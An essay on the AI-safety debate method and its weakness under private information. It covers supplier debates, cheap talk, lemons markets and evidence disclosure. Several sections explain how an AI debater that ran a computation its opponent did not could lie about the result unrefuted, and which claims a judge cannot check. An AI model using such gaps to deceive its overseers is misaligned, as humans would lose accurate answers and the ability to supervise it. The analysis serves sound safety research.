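# Private information and unverifiable computation as a weakness of debate between competing parties

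## The debate game and the case of two suppliers

Debate is a proposed method for getting reliable answers from experts whose work the person asking cannot check. Two experts argue against each other before a judge who knows less than either of them, and the judge picks a winner. The hope is that each expert will expose the other's lies, so that the judge reaches the truth without having to find it alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for training AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to assess directly.

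The experts in the basic arrangement need not be machines, and a reader of the paper soon asked whether two companies competing for a contract could debate in the same way. The objection in reply was that a company can safely lie about its own product when its rival cannot check the claim. The same reply raised this concern about AI systems, because one that has run a long calculation can lie about the result if the other has not run it.

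### How the game works

Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 and, according to Quanta Magazine, hoped to find a way to ask people what they want and have a model do it. This is fairly easy when a person can demonstrate the task, and still manageable when they can only recognise success, as with a robot doing a backflip. It becomes difficult when an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out the flaws, but its criticisms might also be wrong and need criticising in turn. Debate continues this exchange until it reaches a point simple enough for the judge to settle. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post for general readers, compares this to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

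The simplest version has five rules:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to make its own chance of winning as large as possible.

The judge also needs a standard for deciding. Irving and colleagues suggest an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each debater picks its own answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood, as a lawyer with a guilty client might. If both expect honesty to win, both can give the true answer.

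"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge would now side with Bob. Alice answers that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debaters follow a single line of objection and counter-objection rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. A debater who abandons its line, as Alice would by switching to Hawaii, loses.

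A debate can be short because it traces only one path through the huge tree of points and counterpoints that makes up the full case for an answer. If both debaters are strong and trying to win, that path should run through the points that matter most. The paper compares this to the board game Go. An amateur cannot judge a professional's opening move, but can watch two professionals finish the game, count the score and get some evidence about whether the move was good.

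All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a liar facing a capable opponent should expect to lose, and training both debaters to win should push them towards telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical matter.

"AI Safety via Debate" also gives a theoretical reason for optimism, by analogy with the theory of computation. The analogy replaces the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. If both debaters play optimally, this judge can correctly decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. A judge checking one unopposed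 answer can decide only problems in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe to be much smaller. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which the paper lists among the simplifications that later theory should remove.

AI developers use debate mainly as a training method. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate. A company choosing between suppliers would instead hold one debate and sign a contract based on it.

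### What the two debaters share

The early experiments show what makes refutation possible. In the first, two debaters argued over which handwritten digit appeared in an image, one for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Both saw the whole image. The judge, a program that had learned to recognise digits from a few random pixels, saw only the six pixels that the debaters chose to reveal, three each. The judge was right 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, compared with 59.4% when it was given six random pixels instead. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 48.2%. When the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge made any wrong guess, accuracy in the six-pixel game fell to 74.4%.

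These numbers are encouraging for a simple game, but the setup favored honesty. Debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, and both debaters saw the same image, which was hidden from the judge. Irving and colleagues describe the design as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", and both debaters know more than the judge by the same amount.

A second game, which people at OpenAI played, makes the mechanism easier to see. Two human debaters look at a photograph of a cat or a dog and talk to a judge who can't see it. They may lie, and each may reveal only one pixel during the debate. Suppose Alice says that a certain pixel is green. If she is lying, Bob knows it because he sees the same photograph, and he can win by revealing that pixel. If he doesn't, the judge can take his silence as an admission that Alice told the truth. The judge therefore learns mostly from claims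 about pixels that nobody reveals. The players found it extremely difficult to lie, but this was an informal game among colleagues, not a formal experiment.

Bob's threat works because he knows the fact and can show the judge evidence of it that nobody can forge. The paper notes that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin, since the judge then has no such evidence. It also says that the debaters must be roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute. It does not discuss the case in which Alice has seen the coin and Bob has not.

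### The supplier question

The case of two suppliers came up on LessWrong, an online forum that has long hosted discussion of AI safety, in a thread named after the paper *AI Safety via Debate*. The forum's index page, *Debate (AI safety technique)*, dates the thread to 5 May 2018, two days after OpenAI announced the paper. A commenter, Wei Dai, asked whether this kind of debate would be useful among humans. Could a company choose between two potential suppliers by having them debate each other? If so, why had nobody done it? If not, why would debate work among AIs but not humans?

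The question is hard for defenders of debate to answer. Companies spend a lot of money choosing suppliers and would presumably welcome a cheap way to make them honest, so if debate worked as claimed, somebody should have noticed.

Irving, who had no account on the forum, replied through Dai. He said that people already use adversarial debate fairly often, and thought it reasonable to expect designers of AI debates to do better than many of the human versions. Lawyers write the rules for legal debates, and tenured professors write the rules for academic ones. On this view, human debate disappoints because its rules are bad. Another commenter said that something like the supplier debate already happens, since two suppliers may each make a pitch and are free to criticise the other's. (The same commenter suggested that AI debaters have an advantage in being copies of one model.) Dai doubted this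 because, as he understood it, suppliers usually don't see each other's pitches, and showing them might make it easier to collude.

The most relevant reply raised a different objection, based on what each supplier knows, that better rules of argument would not obviously answer. If one supplier claims that "my product is made out of baby unicorns", the other probably cannot refute it, because it does not know how the first supplier makes its product. Each supplier then has a reason to present the most dishonest version of what only it knows.

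The commenter noted that AI debaters can have private information too, because computation can create it. Given plenty of time to prepare, Alice could run a large computation that Bob doesn't run, and if Bob can't verify her claims about it during the debate, she can lie about the result. This weakens the contrast the commenter had just drawn between suppliers, who have secrets, and AI debaters, who work from the same public information. That contrast could have answered Dai's last question by explaining why debate suits AIs better than people.

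### False, unrefuted and irrefutable claims

Private information here means facts that one party knows but the opponent and the judge don't. A supplier's own production records usually count, but the photograph in the cat-and-dog game doesn't, because both debaters can see it.

A claim is false if it describes the world wrongly, whatever happens in the debate. It is unrefuted if the debate ends without the opponent having shown it to be false. This can happen because the claim is true, or because the opponent missed the error, spent its turns on something else, or had no way to expose it. A claim is refutable if, supposing it is false, the opponent could show this within the debate, and irrefutable if the opponent could not.

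On these definitions, whether a statement is refutable does not depend on whether it is true. Alice's statement that a pixel is green is refutable even when the pixel is green, because Bob could have exposed her if it had been red. A supplier's statement about its secret process may be true but irrefutable. Refutability does depend on the opponent and the rules. A rival that has hired the supplier's former production manager may be able to refute claims that other rivals could not, and a claim that an opponent would refute after a week of enquiry can survive an hour's debate.

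What the judge should make of an opponent's silence depends on which kind of claim it follows. Let p be the probability, in the judge's eyes, that a claim is true before the opponent answers, and let r be the chance that the opponent would refute it if it were false. Assume that nobody ever manages to refute a true claim. Once the opponent has failed to refute it, the probability that the claim is true becomes

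p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

If a judge starts by giving a claim an even chance of being true, and the opponent would catch a false claim nine times in ten, the opponent's silence raises the probability to about 91%. If the opponent could never catch a false claim, r is zero and the probability stays at 50%. The risk is that the judge will treat silence about a claim the opponent can't refute like silence about one it can.

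### The reply as two arguments

The commenter wrote two short paragraphs on the point and left some steps unstated. Here is the first argument, about suppliers, with those steps filled in.

Argument 1, from private facts:

- 1a. Each supplier has private information about its own product.
- 1b. The rival cannot learn the relevant facts in time to use them, so claims about them are irrefutable.
- 1c. A supplier can make such claims without showing evidence, and pays no penalty later if they are false.
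- 1d. The buyer gives some weight to a claim that the rival has not refuted.
- Conclusion: each supplier does best by telling the most favourable story about its private information that the buyer will believe, whether or not the story is true.

The commenter stated 1a and 1b, hedging 1b by saying that the rival is "likely" to be unable to refute the claim. The argument also depends on 1c and 1d. The conclusion here is somewhat weaker than the commenter's, which was that suppliers would choose the most dishonest version. The weaker form is safer because a buyer could reject the unicorns without a rival's help. A supplier that wanted to get away with a lie would instead say that its factory scraps one part in a thousand when the true figure is one in fifty.

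The paper itself contains grounds for an objection to premise 1d. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can show that the ignorance is justified. A rival that cannot refute the scrap figure can still say that nobody in the room can check it, and a careful buyer might then ignore the figure. But the buyer would also have to ignore it when it was true, so the better supplier would lose credit for a real advantage.

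Argument 2, from private computation:

- 2a. Both AI debaters start from the same public information.
- 2b. Before the debate, one of them runs a costly computation that the other does not run, so that only the first knows the result.
- 2c. The other debater cannot verify claims about the result during the debate.
- 2d. The judge gives some weight to a claim that the opponent has not refuted.
- Conclusion: the debater that ran the computation can lie about its result and gain by it.

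The commenter made a weaker claim about the debate game than about the suppliers. The suppliers ordinarily have an incentive to lie, whereas Alice "could" run such a computation and would then be free to lie about it. How much this matters depends on how often 2b and 2c are true together, and 2b does not guarantee 2c, because some results are hard to find but easy to check. The two cases also involve different kinds of secret. Bob has all the information he needs to work out the answer himself and lacks only the time or computing power, whereas the rival supplier could not learn what goes on in the other factory by reasoning alone.

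Neither argument contradicts the PSPACE result, which covers only disputes where the correct answer depends entirely on the question put to the debaters. Argument 1 falls outside the theorem because no question a buyer could write down contains a factory's scrap rate. Argument 2 concerns questions the theorem does cover, but Bob lacks the unlimited computing power that the theorem assumes and that would let him rerun Alice's computation.

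## Claims about facts that only one party knows

Each supplier knows things about its own product that nobody else in the room knows (premise 1a of the argument from private facts). Only some of the claims in a pitch depend on such knowledge. The buyer can read the price and measure a sample part, but it can't look up the factory's scrap rate or see whether the waste solvent goes to a treatment plant or into a river.

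Buyers discover some of these facts after the sale. Economists sort the qualities of a product by when a buyer can judge them. Buyers can judge search qualities by inspecting the product before purchase, and experience qualities by using it afterwards. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which remain expensive to judge even after purchase. Jotwell (2010), an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a camera that customers pay extra for because Kodak makes it by green methods. If Kodak quietly dropped those methods, the camera might work just as well and the customers would never know.

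The assumption that a supplier faces no penalty for lying (premise 1c) is therefore most likely to hold for credence qualities. Competition between sellers may not help much here. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, modelled a competitive market whose customers lack the expertise to assess a service before or after they buy it, and found no equilibrium without fraud. Debate is supposed to improve on ordinary competition by letting the rival answer.

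### A rebuttal that would come either way

Suppose a supplier claims to scrap one part in a thousand, and a rival replies that this is untrue. The rival wants the contract, so it would say this whether or not the figure were true. A judge who understands this learns nothing from the reply. Evidence should lower our belief in a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true, and here the reply is certain in both cases. A judge who gave the claim a 40% chance before the reply should still give it 40% afterwards.

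A rebuttal is useful only if the rival can make it when the claim is false but not when it is true. If the supplier really scraps one part in fifty, the rival might have obtained the scrap dealer's receipts. The rival can then show the judge evidence against the claim, so the premise that the rival can't refute it (1b) fails.

### What words alone can do

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a party can make without penalty and that nobody can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with evidence that a party can withhold but not fake. Cheap talk can be useful even between parties with different interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose message influences a receiver's action, which affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth. Under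 some further assumptions, the receiver benefits more from the exchange when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

A version of the model in Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) shows why vagueness helps. Suppose a supplier's capacity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The supplier wants the buyer to think its capacity is 0.1 higher than it is, but no more, because it doesn't want an order it can't fill. The buyer can't trust an exact figure, since the supplier would inflate it. But the supplier can credibly say "low" or "high" if both sides understand the dividing line to be 0.3. The buyer then estimates capacity at the middle of the stated range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A supplier at exactly 0.3 would like the buyer to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates. Suppliers below the line therefore prefer to say "low" and those above it prefer to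 say "high", so nobody gains by lying. If the supplier wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no dividing line would work and the buyer would learn nothing.

Suppliers in a debate lack this kind of restraint because each wants to win whatever the truth is. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe a job applicant, Sally, who wants the more demanding job whether or not she has the ability for it. She would claim to be capable even if she weren't, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

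Adding a second speaker who knows the truth does not help if neither speaker can show evidence, the judge has no other source of information, and the judge must name one of them the winner. The verdict can then depend only on what the two say, and both could say the same things whatever the facts were, so they are playing the same zero-sum game in every case. In such a game, each side has a fixed probability of winning if both play as well as possible. A supplier would therefore win equally often with a good product and with a bad one, even against a rival who knew everything about it.

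Wolitzky describes how a receiver can encourage two informed senders to be honest if it has an option that both dislike. The receiver takes that option if the senders contradict each other, so both have a reason to give the same true account. A buyer could similarly threaten to buy from neither supplier if their accounts conflict. But a supplier that would lose the sale if both were honest also loses it by contradicting the other, so the threat gives it no reason to be honest. The scheme also requires each supplier to know the other's private facts.

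A party can still credibly share some private facts. A supplier wants the buyer to buy something, but it may not care which of its products the buyer picks. Wolitzky works through an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller knows what each of two goods is worth to the buyer. Those two values and the buyer's value from not buying are each drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. If the seller says only which good is better, the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds, and the buyer gains as well. A buyer might therefore believe a supplier that says its metal parts are better than its plastic ones, though a slightly higher profit margin on metal could make the claim unreliable. The ranking doesn't help the buyer much in deciding whose parts to buy, which is the question the debate is meant to settle.

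### The deceived buyer and the sceptical buyer

Two quite different outcomes would fit the prediction in the LessWrong reply that suppliers will present the "most dishonest versions" of what they know. Suppose 40% of suppliers are good. A good supplier's parts cost $100,000 to make and are worth $120,000 to the buyer. A bad supplier's parts cost $50,000 to make and are worth $60,000 to the buyer. All suppliers claim to be good.

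A buyer who believes the claim might pay $110,000, but six times in ten it gets parts worth $60,000. The parts it receives are worth $84,000 on average, so it loses an average of $26,000 per purchase, which is the kind of harm people usually associate with dishonesty.

A sceptical buyer knows that bad suppliers make the same claim as good ones, so it ignores the claim and offers at most $84,000. This keeps the buyer from being cheated, but the good supplier, the one it most wanted to find, can't cover its costs at that price and withdraws. The buyer should then realise that only bad suppliers remain, and offer no more than $60,000.

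Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how far this process can go in a market for used cars ("lemons" are bad cars). In the model, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so a sale could benefit both. Buyers can't tell one car from another, so all cars sell at one price, p. Only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2, which is worth three quarters of p to a buyer. Buyers therefore won't buy at any price, and no cars are sold. The value lost averages half a unit per car.

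According to Akerlof, the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated buyers lose and the trade that never happens because "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market."

A judge who ignores every claim that nobody can check therefore removes the reward for lying (premise 1d), but learns nothing from the debate.

### How much the rival knows

Now suppose the rival can produce real evidence against a false claim with probability q, and assume for now that nobody can produce such evidence against a true one. As before, a supplier is good with probability 0.4, and bad suppliers always claim to be good, since admitting the truth would lose them the contract anyway.

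The earlier formula for an opponent's silence then gives the probability that an unrefuted claim is true:

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6(1 − q)).

The table also shows the probability that the buyer picks a good supplier, which is 0.4(1 + 0.6q). This assumes that two suppliers, each independently good with probability 0.4, compete at the same price and face equally well-informed rivals. The buyer picks the supplier whose claim survives, or picks at random if both claims survive or neither does.

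| Rival's chance of exposing a lie (q) | Belief in an unrefuted claim | Chance of choosing a good supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

The debate is no better than a coin toss when the rival knows nothing, but it gets close to the best possible result when the rival knows a great deal. The best possible result is 0.64, because both suppliers are bad 36% of the time. So whether two suppliers can usefully debate depends heavily on how much each knows, and can show, about the other's affairs. Two bakeries that buy flour from the same mill may know quite a lot about each other, while two chemical firms with secret processes probably don't.

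A moderately informed rival may not be enough to keep the good supplier in the market. At the prices above, the buyer will pay $100,000 only if it thinks the supplier is at least two-thirds likely to be good, which requires q to be at least two thirds. At q = 0.5, the rival catches half of all liars, but the buyer offers only about $94,000 and the good supplier withdraws.

Two features of real debates make the problem worse than the table suggests. First, suppliers choose which claims to make, and a dishonest one will talk about whatever its rival knows least about. If the rival could expose most lies about delivery times but none about raw materials, the dishonest supplier will talk a lot about raw materials. Second, the buyer has to guess q, so even a fairly careful buyer can be deceived. If it thinks q is 0.9 when q is really zero, it will believe an unrefuted claim with probability 0.87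 when it should stay at 0.40.

It is also generous to assume that the rival can never produce convincing evidence against a true claim. Suppose it can produce damaging evidence against 90% of false claims and 30% of true ones, perhaps by quoting an old report out of context. The buyer's belief should then be 0.82 if the rival produces nothing and 0.18 if it produces evidence, so the debate is still informative. If the rival could also produce such evidence against 90% of true claims, the buyer's belief would be 0.40 either way, as with a bare denial.

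### Cases that test the premise

A rival in the same trade may be able to refute a claim about a factory it knows nothing about. If a supplier claims to recover 105 kilograms of copper from ore that contains 100, the rival can show the buyer that this is impossible, even though the supplier's actual yield is private. But general knowledge of the trade only lets the rival refute impossible claims. If the best plants recover 95 kilograms and the supplier recovers 80, the supplier can safely claim 95. And when it takes years of training to see why a claim is impossible, the buyer may have only an interested party's word for it.

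Hiring the supplier's former production manager will help a rival most if the manager can point to something the buyer can check. Otherwise the buyer has only the word of someone the rival now pays. The manager's knowledge also goes out of date, since last year's scrap rate doesn't refute a claim about a machine installed last month. The manager's presence doesn't necessarily discourage lying either. In the model above, a bad supplier loses whether it confesses or the rival exposes it, so it may as well lie. Deterring it would require some penalty for getting caught, beyond losing.

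Claims about future effort are even harder to check. When a supplier promises to put its best engineers on an order, the relevant fact doesn't exist yet, so even perfect knowledge of the supplier's current affairs wouldn't settle whether it will keep the promise. The supplier itself may not know. Farrell and Rabin give the example of two partners who each choose high or low effort. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one works hard, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. Each partner wants the other to believe it will work hard, whatever it actually intends, and has no reason to keep its promise once the other believes it. A rival supplier can attack such a promise only indirectly, for example by showing that the same engineers are already committed elsewhere.

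Private information can give even the better supplier a reason to lie when the truth sounds false. Suppose a supplier has invented a process that produces almost no waste, but the buyer thinks there is only a 5% chance that this is true. Even if the rival would expose a false claim nine times in ten, its failure to do so raises the buyer's belief only to about 34%. The supplier might do better to claim an ordinary scrap rate, which the buyer will accept, even though this lie makes the product look worse than it is.

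### How people behave in experiments

The models above mostly assume that sellers lie whenever it pays and that buyers know this. But real people, Farrell and Rabin remark, neither lie nor question each other's statements as much as game theory suggests they should. They cite a 1995 bargaining experiment by Valley, Thompson, Gibbons and Bazerman in which people with private information could talk before trading. The participants gained more from trade than the theoretical maximum for self-interested bargainers, which Farrell and Rabin take as a sign that some people tell the truth despite having an incentive to lie.

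*Deception and price in a market with asymmetric information* reports a similar result from an experimental market. Only the sellers knew the quality of the goods, and they could tell buyers whatever they wished about it. Most were honest. Those who lied asked lower prices than the honest sellers, possibly to limit the harm to the buyer, but not when the buyer had a social tie to the seller.

In the model, this kind of honesty has the same effect as a well-informed rival. If half of all bad suppliers admitted to being bad, belief in a supplier's claim to be good would be 0.57 even if the rival knew nothing, the same as when every bad supplier lies and the rival catches half of them. It's unclear how far this applies to companies. A company can choose who writes its pitch and pay them for winning, and a person who would hesitate to cheat a stranger in a laboratory may be more willing to round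 up a figure for an employer.

Buyers can also sometimes spot lies without a rival's help. In *How private is private information?*, Belot and van de Ven (2016) had buyers and sellers meet face to face in a game where sellers knew the value of a good and sometimes had a reason to mislead. In some versions, the buyers could question the sellers. The buyers' judgments were more accurate than chance. A supplier may therefore reveal a little of its private information through how it talks, which is a reason to hold a debate in person, though beating chance is a much weaker result than the 0.9 in the table.

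*Cheap Talk, Fraud, and Adverse Selection in Financial Markets*, by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, reports the experiment that bears most directly on the difference between deceived and uninformed buyers. Sellers knew the true quality of their assets, and buyers knew only how quality was distributed. The experimenters first ran the market with no communication to measure how severe the lemons problem was. They then let each seller announce any set of possible qualities, true or not. Sellers often exaggerated, and buyers often believed them and overpaid.

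Even so, the market was more efficient than it had been without communication, because trades went ahead that wary buyers would have refused. The gains came at the buyers' expense. These buyers behaved more like the credulous buyer than the sceptical one, which suggests that premise 1d describes real people fairly well.

In another version, sellers could still be vague by announcing a set of possible qualities, but the set had to include the true one. Efficiency rose further, and the transfer of wealth from buyers to sellers disappeared.

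## When competition brings out evidence that can be shown

A supplier with verifiable evidence is much like the sellers in that last experiment, who could be vague but could not lie. It can show or withhold the evidence, such as a certificate from an independent laboratory, but cannot fake it. The scrap rate is still private, but the supplier could prove it, and a buyer who knows this can ask why it hasn't.

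### How silence becomes bad news

Suppose parts come in four quality levels, 1 to 4, which the buyer considers equally likely. Every supplier has a free test report stating its part's level, and may show the report or withhold it. Each supplier wants the buyer's estimate of that level to be as high as possible.

If nobody showed a report, the buyer would estimate 2.5. A level 4 supplier can beat that by showing its report. The suppliers who stay silent are then at levels 1 to 3 and average 2, so level 3 gains by showing its report too. That leaves levels 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so level 2 also shows its report. Only level 1 has nothing to gain, and the buyer can infer its level from its silence. Economists call this unraveling.

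*Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2025) quotes Akerlof's prediction that something like this would happen in car insurance. If policies let drivers install a GPS tracker, careful drivers would install one to get a lower premium, insurers would conclude that the remaining drivers were worse risks, and insurance without a tracker would become more and more expensive. The careful drivers could prove that they were careful, whereas the good sellers in Akerlof's used-car market left because they couldn't prove that their cars were good.

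Milgrom (1981) proved a general version of the result in *Good News and Bad News* and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer orders. He can report the data exactly, vaguely or not at all, but he can't report anything false. The buyer takes the salesman's motives into account. If the salesman says that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, for example, the buyer may infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. The salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase, provided the buyer always acts on their best guess after hearing a report.

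The proof relies on the salesman always being able to report his data exactly. Whatever he does report must therefore leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the exact data would. But a buyer who reasons correctly doesn't overestimate quality on average, so if none of the buyer's estimates are too low, none can be too high either.

This is a serious challenge to the argument from private facts, which assumes that a supplier can make favourable claims without showing evidence (premise 1c) and that the buyer will give those claims some weight (1d). But a sceptical buyer gives no weight to a claim that the supplier could easily have proved and didn't.

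### Where unraveling stops

Milgrom's buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding evidence, but real buyers often can't, because a supplier may have no evidence and no way to prove that it has none. Suppose half of all suppliers, regardless of quality, have no test report. Suppliers at levels 3 and 4 still disclose their reports if they have them. But some good suppliers are now silent because they have no report, which raises the buyer's estimate of a silent supplier's quality to about 2.17, so a level 2 supplier does better by hiding its report. The buyer gives the same estimate to a level 4 supplier without a report. If nine in ten suppliers have reports, only those at level 1 hide them, and the buyer's estimate for a silent supplier falls to about 1.46.

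Unraveling should therefore work best when the buyer knows that the evidence exists. A buyer may know that every plant in the trade logs its scrap, but is much less likely to know whether a plant has ever tested its parts for some rare fault. When a plant promises future effort, it has no certificate to show.

Disclosure can also cost something. Suppose showing the report costs the supplier as much as 0.6 of a quality level is worth. Suppliers at levels 4 and 3 still disclose, but level 2 has two equilibria, depending on what the buyer expects. If the buyer expects level 2 to stay silent alongside level 1, a level 2 supplier gets 1.5 by staying silent and 1.4 by disclosing, so it stays silent. If the buyer expects level 2 to disclose and treats silence as proof of level 1, a level 2 supplier would get only 1 by staying silent, so it discloses.

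For a supplier with a secret process, the main drawback of showing evidence may be that a rival learns from it how the process works. This is a bigger problem in a debate than in a private sales meeting, because the rival hears the evidence.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of the salesman's data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable items he has, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item reported. Something similar could happen in a debate that limits each side to a few statements. A judge who saw only a supplier's best three test results out of twenty would still learn something, but less than from seeing them all.

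### What a rival adds

So far the buyer has faced one supplier at a time, and the buyer's scepticism alone has been enough to bring out the evidence. It isn't obvious that a debate would add anything.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional view that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They analyzed parties who try to influence a decision with verifiable information, and found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated about strategy, knows which facts matter and knows what each party wants.

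In the example with four levels, the buyer has to understand that a supplier with a good report would have shown it. It also has to know that the report exists and what it measures, because a buyer who has never heard of heat fatigue won't notice that the heat test is missing. Finally, it has to know what the supplier wants. A supplier trying to avoid a large order might hide evidence of high capacity, so the buyer would be wrong to read the supplier's silence as a sign of low capacity.

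Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough to make up for a buyer's lack of this sophistication or knowledge. Suppose a naive buyer infers nothing from silence and estimates every silent supplier at level 2.5. Suppliers at levels 3 and 4 disclose, while those at levels 1 and 2 stay silent, and the buyer overestimates the silent ones by one level on average. Adding a second supplier with its own report doesn't help, because that supplier also hides its report if it is at level 1 or 2.

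The naive buyer may still choose fairly well between the two suppliers. It picks the worse one only when both are silent, their levels are 1 and 2, and it guesses wrong, which happens one time in sixteen. But it will tend to overpay a silent supplier, and it may buy from one when buying from neither would have been better.

Now suppose each supplier also has a copy of the other's report. A supplier at level 3 or 4 shows its own report, as before. If it is at level 1 or 2, its rival shows the report instead, because the buyer's estimate of 2.5 is too high. The buyer always learns the truth without having to think about anyone's motives. Milgrom and Roberts found that sufficiently opposed interests can reduce the need for prior knowledge and sophistication in this way. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) state the condition for complete disclosure, which is that some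 party must want the facts known, whatever they are.

That party must also be able to prove them, which may not hold in the supplier case. If a supplier's parts are good, the supplier wants the buyer to know and can show the report. If the parts are bad, its rival wants the buyer to know, but only the supplier has the report. Nobody is then both able and willing to prove the bad news, so the buyer has to infer it from the supplier's silence, as it would if the rival weren't there.

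A rival without evidence may still help with that inference. Without knowing what this supplier's scrap log contains, it can tell the buyer that every plant in the trade keeps one and suggest asking for it. This helps a buyer who understands suppliers' motives but doesn't know what to ask for. It fits another of Milgrom and Roberts's findings, that in some settings competition and sophisticated scepticism are enough for good decisions together, though neither is enough alone.

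But this tactic can also mislead the buyer. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a court case in which two opposed parties gather evidence and choose what to disclose. In one version, a party can also cross-examine its opponent to try to persuade the court that the opponent withheld something relevant. Without appropriate safeguards, cross-examination made the court's decisions worse. Similarly, the rival supplier has a reason to demand the scrap log whether or not one exists, and the buyer may be unable to tell a supplier that never kept a log from one that is hiding it.

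### Parties that can produce evidence only about themselves

Competition can even reduce the amount of information revealed. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of two firms that each sell a drug. For any given consumer, each drug has a 20% chance of being highly effective, independently of the other. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half do so only if they think that drug is more than 50% likely to be highly effective. Each firm can publish either nothing or results that show every consumer how well its drug would work for them.

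The table gives the share of all consumers who buy from each firm, with firm 1 first.

| | Firm 2 publishes nothing | Firm 2 publishes results |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 publishes nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Firm 1 publishes results | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

If only firm 1 publishes, a fifth of consumers learn that its drug works well for them, and they all buy it. The other four fifths learn that it doesn't, and the half of them who would buy something in any case buy from firm 2, which gets 40% of the market. Each firm therefore does better by publishing nothing, whatever the other does. Both would sell more if both published, so two firms that colluded would agree to publish, and consumers would be better informed than they are under competition.

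The result changes if each firm can also publish results about the other's drug. Each firm then wants to expose its competitor, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium.

In this example, a firm's silence doesn't imply bad results, because the firms choose whether to produce evidence before they know what it will show, and a firm that runs no trial has no result to hide. Similarly, a supplier that has never measured how its parts age can't be hiding the result, though it may have avoided the test for fear of what it would show.

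Gentzkow and Kamenica's general result depends on a condition they call Blackwell-connectedness. It holds if each party, whatever the others reveal, can by itself bring about any more informative outcome that all of them could reach together. When the condition holds, competition never produces less information than collusion, whatever the parties' preferences, but when it fails, competition produces less for some preferences. It fails whenever a firm can reveal information only about itself, which is roughly the situation of a supplier whose rival knows nothing about the supplier's factory.

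Two of Gentzkow and Kamenica's assumptions matter for debate. The parties move at the same time, and no party can drown out another's evidence with useless messages. But debaters usually take turns, and Gentzkow and Kamenica note that when parties move in sequence, one may withhold evidence it would like the judge to see, because showing it would lead others to reveal something worse.

The comparison with collusion is also of little use for understanding a strictly zero-sum debate, in which the parties' combined payoff is the same whatever the judge learns. Ravindran and Cui (2020) study such debates in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*. In their model, the parties can run independent experiments on the disputed question, and for most zero-sum preferences the judge learns the truth in every equilibrium. If there are only two possible answers, this holds as long as one party cares how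 much the judge learns.

This is probably the most encouraging result for debate in this literature, but it requires that each party can investigate the question. For some facts, a buyer could meet that requirement by giving each supplier some of the other's parts to test, though it would find it harder to let each inspect the other's factory.

### When a second party changes what the first reveals

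A second party can affect the judge by what it reveals and by how it changes the first party's behaviour. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) analyses the second effect. In its model, each party may have evidence, can't fake it, and always wants to push the judge's belief in one direction. Each party's evidence is independent of the other's, given the truth. If showing and hiding evidence are both free, each party discloses exactly what it would have disclosed alone, so the judge gains from hearing both.

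This changes if disclosure is costly. Suppose a supplier has evidence that its parts are 70% likely to last ten years, and the buyer will put the chance at 50% if the supplier stays silent. Showing the evidence raises the buyer's estimate by 20 percentage points, but costs the supplier as much as a 15-point increase is worth to it. If the supplier is the buyer's only source of information, it will show the evidence, because the gain exceeds the cost.

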